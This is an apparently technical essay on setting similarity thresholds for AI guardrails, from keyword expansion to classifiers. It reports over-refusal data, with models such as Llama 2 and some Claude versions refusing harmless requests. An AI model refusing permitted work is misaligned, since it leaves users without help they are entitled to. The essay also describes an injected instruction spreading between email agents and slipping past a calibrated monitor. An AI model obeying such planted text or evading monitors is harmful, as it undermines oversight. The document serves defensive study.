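At τ = 0.60 the filter misses five harmful messages and blocks 366 harmless ones, so with *w* = 20 the cost is 5 × 20 + 366 = 466. The last two columns show the cost if somebody deletes "anti-money laundering" first:

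| τ | w = 20 | w = 50 | w = 20, term deleted | w = 50, term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 382 | 952 | 382 | 952 |
| 0.85 | 682 | 1,252 | 382 | 952 |
| 0.75 | 523 | 853 | 223 | 553 |
| 0.60 | 466 | 616 | 166 | 316 |
| 0.50 | 596 | 596 | 296 | 296 |
| 0.45 | 5,596 | 5,596 | 5,296 | 5,296 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.90 if *w* is 20 and 0.50 if *w* is 50. Few banks could say which value of *w* is closer to their own view, so the optimal threshold is much less certain than it appears from the arithmetic. Deleting one bad term roughly halves the lowest cost in both cases.

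The bank can do better still by deciding on each term separately. A term is worth adding if *w* times the number of harmful messages it catches exceeds the number of harmless ones it blocks. With *w* = 20, the bank would add "laundering cash", "clean dirty money" and "smurfing", but not "structuring", which catches 5 harmful messages and blocks 150 harmless ones (20 × 5 is less than 150). The filter then catches 24 harmful messages and blocks six harmless ones, for a weighted error of 106.

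This rule doesn't use the similarity score, because the score adds nothing once somebody knows how people use a term. The threshold mainly determines which terms a person looks at. It can be quite low if someone reviews the candidates, but it should be high if the software adds them automatically. In the automatic case, a frequency limit would also help. If the software held back every term that occurs in more than 50 messages a day, a threshold of 0.60 would add the same three terms as the rule above.

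Frequencies are easy to get from the message log, but somebody has to read messages to find out how many are harmful. The bank could add all eight terms in a mode that logs matches without blocking them, then read every match for the rare terms and 50 for each of the others. That comes to 280 messages for one day's traffic. The estimates for common terms would be rough, since a sample of 50 of the 155 "structuring" messages has about a one in seven chance of including none of the five harmful ones.

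A guardrail with several remedial actions can have a threshold for each. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that scores how likely a message is to be an attack on a chatbot. They set the threshold for flagging a message to maximise the F1 score, and the threshold for blocking it to maximise precision. Using two thresholds is sensible, but maximising precision alone is risky, because a threshold so high that it blocks only one obvious attack and misses the rest has a precision of 100%.

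The same system also blocks replies whose cosine similarity to its confidential instructions is at least 0.85. Ahmed and colleagues chose this value to keep misses low, accepting more false positives. However, a lower cutoff would miss fewer leaks, and a loose paraphrase of the instructions might well score below 0.85.

### The same threshold with another embedding model

A threshold that works with one embedding model can fail completely with another. The best evidence comes from the software company API7, whose AISIX gateway sits between applications and language models. AISIX compares whole messages with example phrases rather than expanding a word list, but it also computes cosine similarity with off-the-shelf embedding models.

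API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails* reports a test of five models on 1 September 2026. The company wrote 250 test messages, half in English and half in Chinese, for policies on weapons, illicit drugs, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), personal data and mentions of competitors. Each language had 75 attacks, 40 harmless messages (25 of them on a related topic) and ten copies of the examples, which served as a check.

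The table shows the results for English messages and English examples. The fifth column shows the lowest threshold that blocked no more than 5% of the harmless messages, and the last column is the average of API7's results for five kinds of attack.

| Model | Highest unrelated harmless score | Highest related harmless score | Median attack score | Threshold for 5% | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
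| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 | 63% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 | 47% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 | 59% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 | 49% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 | 89% |

A threshold of 0.55 blocked none of the harmless messages with text-embedding-3-large and 55% of them with gemini-embedding-001. It would still be a poor choice for text-embedding-3-large, because it missed more than half of the attacks.

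Gemini-embedding-001 gave unrelated text the highest scores of the five models, but it also separated attacks from harmless messages best. With this model, 12% of attacks scored at or below the highest-scoring harmless message on a related topic, compared with 44% to 57% for the other four. With those four, any threshold low enough to catch more than about 56% of attacks also blocks at least one legitimate question on a related topic.

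The thresholds are approximate. Five percent of 40 messages is only two, so the real rate of wrongful blocks could easily be three times as high. API7 also chose each threshold on the same messages it used to measure the results. The difference between models is far too large for these two problems to explain.

Language can also affect the scores. When API7 compared Chinese messages with the English examples, the median attack score for text-embedding-3-large fell from 0.487 to 0.378, below the model's threshold of 0.43. With Chinese examples, it rose to 0.463. The median for bge-m3 hardly changed. A bank that expands English keywords into German should therefore check the German scores separately.

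None of these thresholds applies directly to keywords, because comparing two terms is different from comparing a message with an example. A company can measure how its model scores unrelated terms by comparing each base keyword with a few hundred random terms from the database. A threshold near the top of the range of these scores would add unrelated terms.

Product documentation is not a reliable source of thresholds. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* uses 0.47 in an example with text-embedding-3-small, but chose that value only to separate two test requests. API7 advises against using it in production, and AISIX has no default for new guardrails. Using 0.47 with gemini-embedding-001 could block completely unrelated messages. Some older AISIX guardrails still use the former default of 0.75. With text-embedding-3-small, that threshold would probably catch little besides near copies of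 the guardrail's examples.

WSO2, another gateway maker, does supply a default threshold, which is 0.65 for denied phrases in its *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*. WSO2 advises starting at 0.65, but it also recommends 0.85 to 0.94 for most uses and warns that 0.60 to 0.74 may block loosely related prompts. Its own examples use 0.75 and 0.80. WSO2 gives the same guidance for embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, although API7's figures suggest that 0.85 would be far too high for OpenAI's. WSO2 also describes higher values as stricter blocking, but raising the threshold makes the guardrail block fewer messages.

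The 2026 application leaves the value of the similarity threshold open, which in view of these differences is probably the right choice.

### Deriving a threshold from the number of synonyms

Choosing a threshold by testing requires labelled examples. *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding* (Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury, 2016) derives a threshold without them, based on how many close neighbours an average word should have.

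They trained word2vec on Wikipedia, which gave them embeddings for about 580,000 terms. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give slightly different similarities for the same pair of words. The differences are larger for rare words and for pairs with low similarity. The researchers trained five models for each embedding length and treated the similarity of each pair as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The expected number of neighbours of a word *b* at threshold τ is then

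N(τ) = Σₓ P(cos(b, x) ≥ τ)

If three terms have probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.15 of reaching the threshold, and all other terms have a probability of zero, the expected number of neighbours is 1.6.

The researchers averaged N(τ) over 100 varied words and set the threshold where that average equaled 1.6, the average number of synonyms for a term in WordNet. When they changed only the length of the embeddings, the threshold fell from 0.818 at 100 dimensions to 0.756 at 200, 0.708 at 300 and 0.675 at 400.

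They tested these thresholds by expanding search queries on four collections of news and other documents. They also tried a range of other thresholds, but none gave significantly better results. On three of the collections, expanding queries using the derived threshold for embeddings with 300 numbers was significantly better than no expansion by the main measure of ranking quality. Rekabsaz, Lupu and colleagues (2017) reached the same conclusion in *Exploration of a Threshold for Similarity based on Uncertainty in Word Embedding*, using four methods of scoring documents.

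Taking a fixed number of neighbours worked much worse than using a similarity threshold. Adding one or two neighbours per word gave slightly better results than no expansion, but the results got rapidly worse with more. This is because words differ greatly in how many close neighbours they have. At the derived threshold, "book" had five neighbours and "estimate" had none, as did almost half of the 508 query terms. Always taking ten neighbours would have added ten bad terms to each of those.

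Many keywords may have no related terms worth adding, which is useful to know when building a guardrail. The derivation is less convincing than the results, because matching the average number of synonyms doesn't mean that the neighbours are synonyms. The five neighbours for "book" were "publish", "republish", "foreword", "reprint" and "essay". WordNet also has little recent slang, and Rekabsaz and colleagues left its phrases out of the count, so 1.6 is probably too low for a list that needs both. A company could still use the method with a different target. If a reviewer has time for 20 candidates per keyword, the software can find the threshold that returns 20 on average and let the number vary by keyword.

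### A threshold for each keyword

A single threshold for all keywords is simple, but unwanted terms score higher for some keywords than for others. Suppose that for one keyword, wanted terms score above 0.75 and unwanted terms below 0.70, while for another, wanted terms score above 0.60 and unwanted terms below 0.55. A global threshold of 0.72 would miss wanted terms for the second keyword, and a global threshold of 0.58 would add unwanted terms for the first. Setting the first keyword's threshold to 0.72 and the second's to 0.58 avoids both errors.

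The closest evidence comes from semantic caches, which save money by reusing a language model's earlier answer when a new prompt is similar enough to a stored one. An early paper, *MeanCache* (2024), found that the best threshold depended on the embedding model. The best threshold for one model was 0.78, and the 0.7 suggested for GPTCache, a popular caching program, was suboptimal.

*vCache* (2026) argues that using one threshold for all prompts leads to unpredictable error rates and too few reused answers. It instead learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt and lets the user set the maximum error rate. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) explains that because the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, a single threshold either exceeds the error limit or accepts hardly anything beyond exact matches.

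The method fits a curve to each stored prompt. In a simplified form, the probability that the stored answer is right for a new prompt with similarity *s* is

P(right | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(s − t)))

Here *t* is the similarity at which the answer is right half the time, and *g* determines how steep the curve is. For example, suppose *g* is 30 and a new prompt has a similarity of 0.85 to two stored prompts. If *t* is 0.70 for the first and 0.90 for the second, their answers have a 99% and an 18% probability of being right, so the same score justifies reusing only the first answer. To learn the curve, the cache sometimes calls the model anyway and checks whether the new answer agrees with the stored one.

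Two later papers qualify this result. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), vCache stayed well within a 1% error limit but reused few answers. Depending on the data, its error rate was 19% to 57% of that limit, and it answered 0.4% to 14% of prompts from the cache. A newer method answered 4% to 17% from the cache.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that, for its error limit, vCache counts a stored answer as right if the language model would give the same answer again, even if both are wrong. In the paper's own version of vCache, which used a smaller embedding model than the original, the language model was right only 8% to 38% of the time, so most of the reused answers were wrong without breaking the limit. A guardrail would have the same weakness. If a careless reviewer approves "tax evasion", a threshold learned from that decision will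 count the approval as correct.

The main obstacle to copying vCache is the lack of data. A cache can check its answers by calling the model, but a person has to judge each expansion term. A keyword with 20 candidates provides at most 20 observations, and once someone has reviewed all 20, a threshold is no longer needed.

An easier way to adapt the threshold to each keyword is to compare its candidates with random terms. If a keyword's similarity to random terms averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a threshold five standard deviations above the average is 0.70. For a keyword with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.75. This corrects for keywords that are similar to most terms, but neither method would remove "anti-money laundering" from the bank's list.

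### A calibrated threshold on new text

Calibration means choosing a threshold by its error rate on sample text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) shows that calibration can fail badly when the sample differs from the text the guardrail later checks. The study tested DonkeyRail, a public guardrail meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. DonkeyRail compares an agent's reply with the documents the agent has read and raises an alarm if they are too similar, since the agent may be copying an attacker's instructions.

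DonkeyRail uses three older measures of text overlap instead of embeddings. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms. A classifier combines the three measures into a score from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5.

Xiao set up a chain of three e-mail agents and put a harmless stand-in for an attack in one of the first agent's background e-mails. It was an instruction to add seven to a ticket number, print the result on a separate line, and pass the instruction on. Each later agent received the previous agent's reply and a new ticket number. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as functional if both later agents printed the correct results for their own ticket numbers, which they could not do by copying an earlier result. Xiao tested 72 versions of the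 instruction, including paraphrases and encoded text. The first agent's reply was functional for 19 versions with the language model gpt-6-luna and for none with gpt-6.1-sol.

For comparison, the agents also wrote 192 legitimate test replies for each model, divided equally between ordinary acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and reuse of a template. The user had explicitly asked for the quotations and templates. The results for gpt-6-luna were:

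| Threshold | Functional replies detected | Functional replies missed | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 11 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Calibrated | 1 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 15 of 192 |

At the default threshold, 68 of the 70 false alarms were on quotations and templates. Every reply that correctly reproduced the requested text set off the alarm. But one functional reply scored only 0.013, even though both later agents followed the instruction it passed on.

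To set the calibrated threshold, Xiao used another 192 legitimate replies and placed the cutoff just above the fourth-highest score, allowing at most three false alarms. There were none on those replies, but there were 15 on the test replies, which used new request templates and document formats. For gpt-6.1-sol, there were none on the calibration replies and 69 on the test replies. In an earlier experiment with shared templates, the calibrated threshold caused no false alarms on the test replies but missed all 13 functional replies.

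A better threshold would hardly have helped, because the scores separated functional from legitimate replies poorly. The measure of separation here is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. This probability was 0.998 on DonkeyRail's original test data, where the "attacks" were texts containing a fixed phrase. For functional versus legitimate replies, it was 0.64 in the main experiment and 0.41 in the earlier one. Xiao also proves that a perfect result on one set of labels guarantees nothing about the result on another, unless the two sets are linked in some further way.

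Xiao found a simpler error in the published evaluation of DonkeyRail. For 21 versions of the classifier, the evaluation program estimated error rates at the threshold by drawing a line between neighbouring points on a curve instead of counting errors. For one version, it reported false alarms on 50% of harmless texts, when the true figure was 1.5%. Anyone who calibrates a threshold should count errors at the exact threshold they will use.

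DonkeyRail measures word overlap, so its eight misses are not evidence about embeddings, which should recognise at least some of the paraphrases. Embeddings would still raise false alarms on quotations, because a text copied word for word has a cosine similarity of 1 to the original. Calibration could also fail with embeddings, as with any score, because the failure came from a change in the legitimate text. A bank that calibrates its filter on customers' questions should expect a different error rate when the compliance department starts using the assistant.

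The experiment used only one harmless instruction, and half of the legitimate tasks asked for close copying, which is probably a far larger share than in ordinary e-mail. The 95% interval for the share of functional replies detected at the default threshold is also wide, from 35% to 77%.

### Similarity and confidence

*Dynamic and Adaptive Semantic Guardrail Expansion for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* uses a similarity threshold for the search and a separate, adjustable confidence threshold for the resulting rules. The application describes a term's confidence value as the probability that the term is truly similar to the base keyword. A context marker can also have a confidence value, which is the probability that it belongs with the term.

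If the cosine similarity were also the confidence value, a separate confidence threshold would add very little. For a rule based only on a term, the higher of the two thresholds would determine whether the rule applies. If the rule also has a marker and the software multiplies the two values, a score of 0.79 for "clean dirty money" and 0.85 for the marker would give 0.67. The software would discard this rule at a confidence threshold of 0.70, even though the term had passed a similarity threshold of 0.75.

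A cosine similarity is also not a probability. It can be negative, and it changes with the embedding model. In API7's test, the median score of the same attacks was 0.448 with one model and 0.731 with another. In the experiment on marijuana slang, every candidate had a similarity of at least 0.46 to "ganja". If these scores were probabilities, at least about 46% of the candidates would have been names for the drug, but only 32.5% were.

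Past decisions can turn scores into probabilities. Suppose a reviewer has judged 200 candidates:

| Similarity | Candidates | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 70 | 14 | 20% |

A new candidate with a score of 0.75 then has a confidence of about 35%. With more data, a curve like vCache's could replace the three bands. The company has to repeat this process for every embedding model, and probably for every kind of rule.

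These figures estimate how likely a reviewer is to accept a term, which is more useful than the probability in the application. "Anti-money laundering" is very similar to "money laundering", so an accurate similarity estimate would give it a high confidence value, even though the bank would not want to block it.

### Tuning on user feedback

According to the application, the software can adjust both thresholds after deployment. It collects feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written comments, to identify false positives and false negatives. It then raises the thresholds if the new rules are too broad or lowers them if they are too narrow.

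Users report wrongful blocks much more readily than misses. At a threshold of 0.75, the bank's filter wrongly blocks 303 messages a day. If one in ten of those blocks leads the user to press the thumbs-down button, the bank receives about 30 complaints a day. The filter also misses 11 harmful messages, but someone who has just learned how smurfing works has no reason to complain and may even press the thumbs-up button.

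The software classifies the rules as too broad and raises the threshold to 0.85. About 30 complaints remain because "anti-money laundering" is still on the list, and misses rise to 19. The software then raises the threshold to 0.90, which nearly ends the complaints, but the filter catches only 10 of the 29 harmful messages. If "anti-money laundering" had been deleted and the original threshold kept, nearly all the complaints would have ended and the filter would still have caught 18 harmful messages.

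Human review does not fix this if reviewers see only what the guardrail has flagged. In the system built by Ahmed and colleagues, people check the replies that the software escalates, so they never see an attack that no part of the software detected. The attacks and false alarms they confirm become training data each month.

Reading a random sample of the messages that passed is an inefficient way to find misses. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and misses 11, reading 1,000 of them would turn up about one miss. Searching the log for terms at a similarity just below the threshold is much quicker. At 0.75, a search for "smurfing" returns nine messages, six of them harmful.

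This works only if the software keeps the candidates it rejected, with their scores. API7 has AISIX record scores for allowed messages too, because a log of would-be blocks stays empty when the threshold is slightly too high, and an administrator could easily conclude there was nothing to catch. Searching just below the threshold won't find terms that score far lower or are missing from the database, such as a money launderer's private code words, so the bank still needs to read a small random sample of other messages.

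## Harmless uses of a harmful term

No similarity threshold can separate harmless uses of "structuring" from harmful ones, because the bank's customers use the word both for arranging loans and for hiding cash. Most expansion terms have this problem to some degree, even when they are true synonyms of the base keyword.

### Why true synonyms add wrongful blocks

"Terminate", "execute", "eliminate" and "take out" can all mean "kill", but people also terminate contracts, execute programs, eliminate duplicates and take out insurance. Each synonym added to a filter therefore makes it block more harmless messages. If each term occurs harmlessly in 0.5% of an assistant's messages, independently of the others, a filter with one term wrongly blocks 0.5% of messages and a filter with 20 terms wrongly blocks 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

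As a keyword list gets longer, wrongful blocks rise almost in proportion to its length, but recall grows more slowly. If 60% of threats contain "kill", the other 19 terms on a 20-term list can add at most 40 percentage points of recall between them, and the rarer ones add very little.

A keyword filter on outputs can even rate a refusal as more harmful than a dangerous answer. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a keyword score for harmful replies. A polite refusal scores 30 because it contains "harmful", "illegal" and "address" (as in "I cannot address that request"), while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. The score can therefore fall when an attack succeeds and the model stops refusing. Used as a guardrail, it would block the agent's refusals and let some dangerous answers through.

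### Judging context by sentiment

The 2026 application uses context markers to separate harmless from harmful uses, such as "kill process ABC" from "I want to kill someone". For each expansion term, the software determines the term's sentiment, or emotional tone, in a set of contexts, which can come from the base guardrail, a library of common business situations or the current conversation. The sentiment is either a category or a number that the software compares with a threshold. The software uses the sentiment to determine whether the term is appropriate in each context, and the rule activates only in the inappropriate ones.

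This works for the application's own pair, because the first message is neutral and the second is hostile. It fails for the two messages below, with invented scores from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive):

| Message | Sentiment | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "I keep thinking about killing myself and I'm scared. Who can I call?" | 0.05 | Answer |
| "Could you kindly suggest how to kill my neighbour and make it look like an accident? Many thanks!" | 0.75 | Block |

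If the filter blocks everything below 0.4, it rejects the message from the person asking for help and lets the would-be murderer's through. Moving the threshold doesn't help, since any value low enough to pass the first message also passes the second. Tone reflects how people feel, or how they want to appear, but the rule is about what the agent would help them do. Attackers can also choose their tone, and extreme politeness is one of the attacks in Vassilev's survey.

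Sentiment may also depend on whom a message mentions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) is an audit of C4, a huge collection of web text for training language models. In paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally coloured words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". A sentiment classifier trained on such text might rate messages about Arabs as slightly more negative, and a filter based on it would block more of them. The audit found a matching bias in one question-answering model but did not show that the text had caused it.

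The application's sample marker treats "kill" as inappropriate when the context is a human, or as appropriate only when the context is a piece of software. This is a much better criterion than tone, and it would also stop the polite message about the neighbour. It would still block the distressed person's message, which is about a human. To allow that message, the marker would have to distinguish a request for a phone number from a request for a method.

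### What a marker has to recognise

A useful catalogue of harmless uses comes from a test of chat models. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless questions whose vocabulary resembles that of dangerous ones, with 25 questions for each of ten types. The last column below is an interpretation of what a context marker would need to detect:

| Type | Example | What the marker must detect |
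|---|---|---|
| Second meaning | Buying a can of coke | The sense of the word |
| Figure of speech | Killing time at the airport | The sense of the phrase |
| Harmless target | Killing weeds | What the action is aimed at |
| Harmless setting | Building a weapon in Minecraft | Whether the action is real |
| Definition | "What is LSD?" | The kind of information requested |
| Historical event | The Trail of Tears | The kind of information requested |
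| Public information | The address of the White House | Whose information it is |
| Fictional character's private information | James Bond's social security number | Whose information it is |
| Real discrimination, nonsensical group | Why white grapes should not have children | Whether the group is real |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | Why gay people cannot travel through time | Whether the claim makes sense |

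*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a longer list of 18 types to generate training data. It adds professional contexts, statistics, satire, political metaphors and terms that sound dangerous only to people from another culture.

None of these types depends on tone. For most keyword lists, a marker would mainly have to identify the target of the action, the kind of help the person wants and whether the situation is real. The bank could use the target to distinguish structuring a loan from structuring cash deposits. It could use the kind of help to distinguish "What is smurfing?" from a request for help planning the deposits.

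Of the three, it is riskiest to rely on whether the situation is real, because anyone can claim to be writing a novel. Röttger and colleagues suggest it may be worth refusing some harmless requests about fiction to close this loophole.

### What XSTest found in 2023

Röttger and colleagues also wrote 200 dangerous questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example from "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A plain keyword filter that blocks "kill" stops both questions.

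The researchers put all 450 questions to chat models of the time and classified the answers by hand:

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Dangerous, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original safety instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, without them | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without them | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
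| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

With its original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about harmless settings. It usually identified the question as being about a game but still refused. Mistral 7B without safety instructions answered almost everything, including most of the dangerous questions. GPT-4 did well on both sets, and most of its mistakes were refusals to give private details of fictional characters.

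Counting refusals by matching opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on harmless questions, compared with 8.4% when the researchers counted by hand. One of the answers wrongly counted as a refusal began by expressing sympathy for the death of a hamster.

Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting, in which a model learns to react to a word regardless of its meaning in the sentence. They suspected that words like "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous examples during safety training, but they could not check because the training data was not public.

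*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests this more directly by training five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful queries. For each version, only the roughly 51 answers to queries containing a particular word, such as "kill" or "money", included an explicit refusal. Each version became less willing to answer harmless questions containing its own word, while its behaviour on other questions hardly changed. Even a model that reads whole sentences can therefore learn something close to a keyword rule from about 50 examples.

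### More recent tests

The chat models tested in XSTest are out of date. Current guard models, language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe, can do quite well on the same questions. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard model that writes a short argument for a harmless reading and another for a harmful reading before it decides. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless questions and caught 97% of the dangerous ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a model that skips the written arguments wrongly flagged 4.0%, two fewer of the 250 harmless questions.

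Error rates vary widely between tests, though. The same version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, another collection of labelled prompts. It was trained on a different collection, which may use a different definition of unsafe. *PGuard* (2026) reports average error rates over XSTest and OR-Bench, a much larger set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The rate was 6% for the best version of the paper's own guard, 14% to 15% for other versions and 22% for a competitor called SIREN. But in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, rejected only 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts.

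A guardrail's error rate on ordinary messages matters more to a company than its error rate on trick questions. Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of 805 ordinary prompts in the same experiment, and the PGuard models blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic. At these rates, an assistant that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would block between 140 and 510 of them.

Some guard models still flag harmless prompts because they contain alarming words. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts built around words unusually common in attempts to override a model's instructions. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used it to compare guard models. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% for prompts with one such word to 10.6% for prompts with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and two other models had no false positives. Guard models can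 evidently avoid this sensitivity to single words, but a company can't assume that its own classifier does.

Chat models also differ widely in how often they refuse legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target protein. One version used a harmless human protein, another a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the last a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Refusal rates for the harmless version ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

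Models that refused more harmless requests did not always refuse more risky ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the harmless versions and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77%, yet both refused all of the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the harmless versions and 82% of the riskiest. Even the riskiest versions described plausible research, so refusing all of them is not clearly right. Nearly all the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter with a few standard replies.

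These results may not hold for newer models or other tasks. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of 1,490 requests about laboratory protocols, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) covered several subject areas and counted only 82 refusals in 29,140 answers from ten models. Most of those refusals were on questions about safety. Over-blocking now appears concentrated in particular subjects, so an average over all messages can hide a serious problem for one group of users.

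### Whose text a word list removes

The C4 audit examined whose writing a word list removes. The makers of C4 had deleted every web page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about topics such as same-sex marriage.

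The audit also estimated how often the list removed text in different dialects of English:

| Dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

A statistical model assigned the dialects, which it had learned from tweets and US census data, so the figures describe writing styles and not the writers themselves. A model trained on tweets may also misjudge some longer pages, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

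The percentages don't apply to an agent's filter, partly because web pages are much longer than chat messages and so more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, about 10% of 1,000-word pages contain at least one, compared with 0.12% of 12-word messages. The C4 list also consisted largely of sexual and offensive words, whose use differs between groups much more than the use of "money laundering" probably does.

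The underlying problem does carry over to agents. If one group uses a listed word harmlessly more often than another, the filter blocks that group more often, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Expansion could make this worse. "Lesbian" often occurs near sexual terms on the web, so a search for neighbours of "porn" might well add it to the list, and the filter would then block an employee asking about parental leave for lesbian couples. The consequences are also more direct than in C4, because an agent's filter stops a person from getting help, whereas C4's list kept text from a model. A company can check for this problem by comparing wrongful blocks between countries, departments or customer groups.

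### A list that selects and a classifier that decides

A company can keep a broad list and avoid most of the wrongful blocks by using the list only to select messages for a classifier to check. The classifier blocks or allows each one based on its full text. In effect, it replaces all the separate context markers.

A word list with high recall and poor precision works well as a first filter before a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of 6,178 terms to filter training data. In their tests, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but its precision was only 58% on one test set and 44% on another with additional web pages. The list would be a bad filter alone, but it rarely stops a relevant document from reaching the classifier.

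At a threshold of 0.50, the bank's list matched 29 harmful and 596 harmless messages a day. If a classifier then clears 95% of the harmless messages and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, the filter blocks about 30 harmless messages and 26 harmful ones. Its precision rises from about 5% to about 47%, but it misses three more harmful messages a day. The catch rates of the two stages multiply, so if a list catches 80% of all harmful messages and the classifier keeps 90% of those, the whole system catches 72%.

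The bank does not have to send every match to the classifier. It could block "laundering cash", "clean dirty money" and "smurfing" outright, since those messages are mostly harmful, and drop the terms that catch nothing harmful. Only "structuring" would then need the classifier. The last two columns use the cost from the earlier example, in which one miss is as bad as *w* wrongful blocks:

| Design | Harmful caught, out of 29 | Harmless blocked | Precision | w = 20 | w = 50 |
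|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 29 | 596 | 5% | 596 | 596 |
| Classifier for every match | 26.1 | 29.8 | 47% | 88 | 175 |
| Classifier for "structuring" only | 28.5 | 13.5 | 68% | 24 | 39 |

The selective design is better than the list alone on every measure except missed messages, which increase by half a message a day. It also requires the bank to know how people use each term.

The classifier's error rates are the weak point of this calculation. ARBITER's results on XSTest would give a precision of about 50%, slightly better than the invented rates. Its results on AEGIS2.0, where it caught 92% of unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 38% of safe ones, would give about 10%. Every message the classifier receives contains a listed term, so a classifier with lexical overfitting will tend to repeat the list's mistakes. The bank should therefore measure error rates on messages that the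 list has selected, and measure them again when the messages change, since a calibrated threshold failed on new text in Xiao's experiment.

A general-purpose language model used as the classifier can also block harmless work. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), a language model judged whether groups of agents working on ordinary test questions were behaving safely. It blocked 17% to 54% of this harmless work, depending on the test. Qwen3Guard, a specialised guard model, blocked none of it, but a guard that rarely blocks anything, including attacks, could get the same result.

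Some classifiers, like word lists, can show which words caused a block. ARBITER, for example, copies out the words on which it bases a decision to block. When researchers deleted those words from harmful prompts, its average probability for "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. These words therefore affect its decisions, but they are not always the whole reason for them.

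Delay depends heavily on the classifier. ARBITER took 0.66 seconds per prompt on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI processor, while a version that did not write out its reasoning took 0.07 seconds. If the keyword list screens messages first, only the 625 that match have to wait, and checking them takes about seven minutes of computing a day. Checking all of an assistant's 10,000 daily messages would take just under two hours. One processor could easily manage that, but users would wait an extra 0.66 seconds for every reply.

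At that volume, the list mainly helps by reducing wrongful blocks. If the classifier checked every message and wrongly stopped 5% of the harmless ones, as the worst of the PGuard models did on real traffic, it would block about 500 people a day instead of 30. But it could also catch harmful messages that contain no listed term, which neither a longer list nor a better context marker can do. Classifiers that work on message embeddings could check every message with much less delay.

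## Comparing whole messages instead of expanding the list

Whole-message matching converts each incoming message into a single embedding and compares it with the embeddings of stored examples. It uses the same mathematics as keyword expansion but doesn't produce a longer word list.

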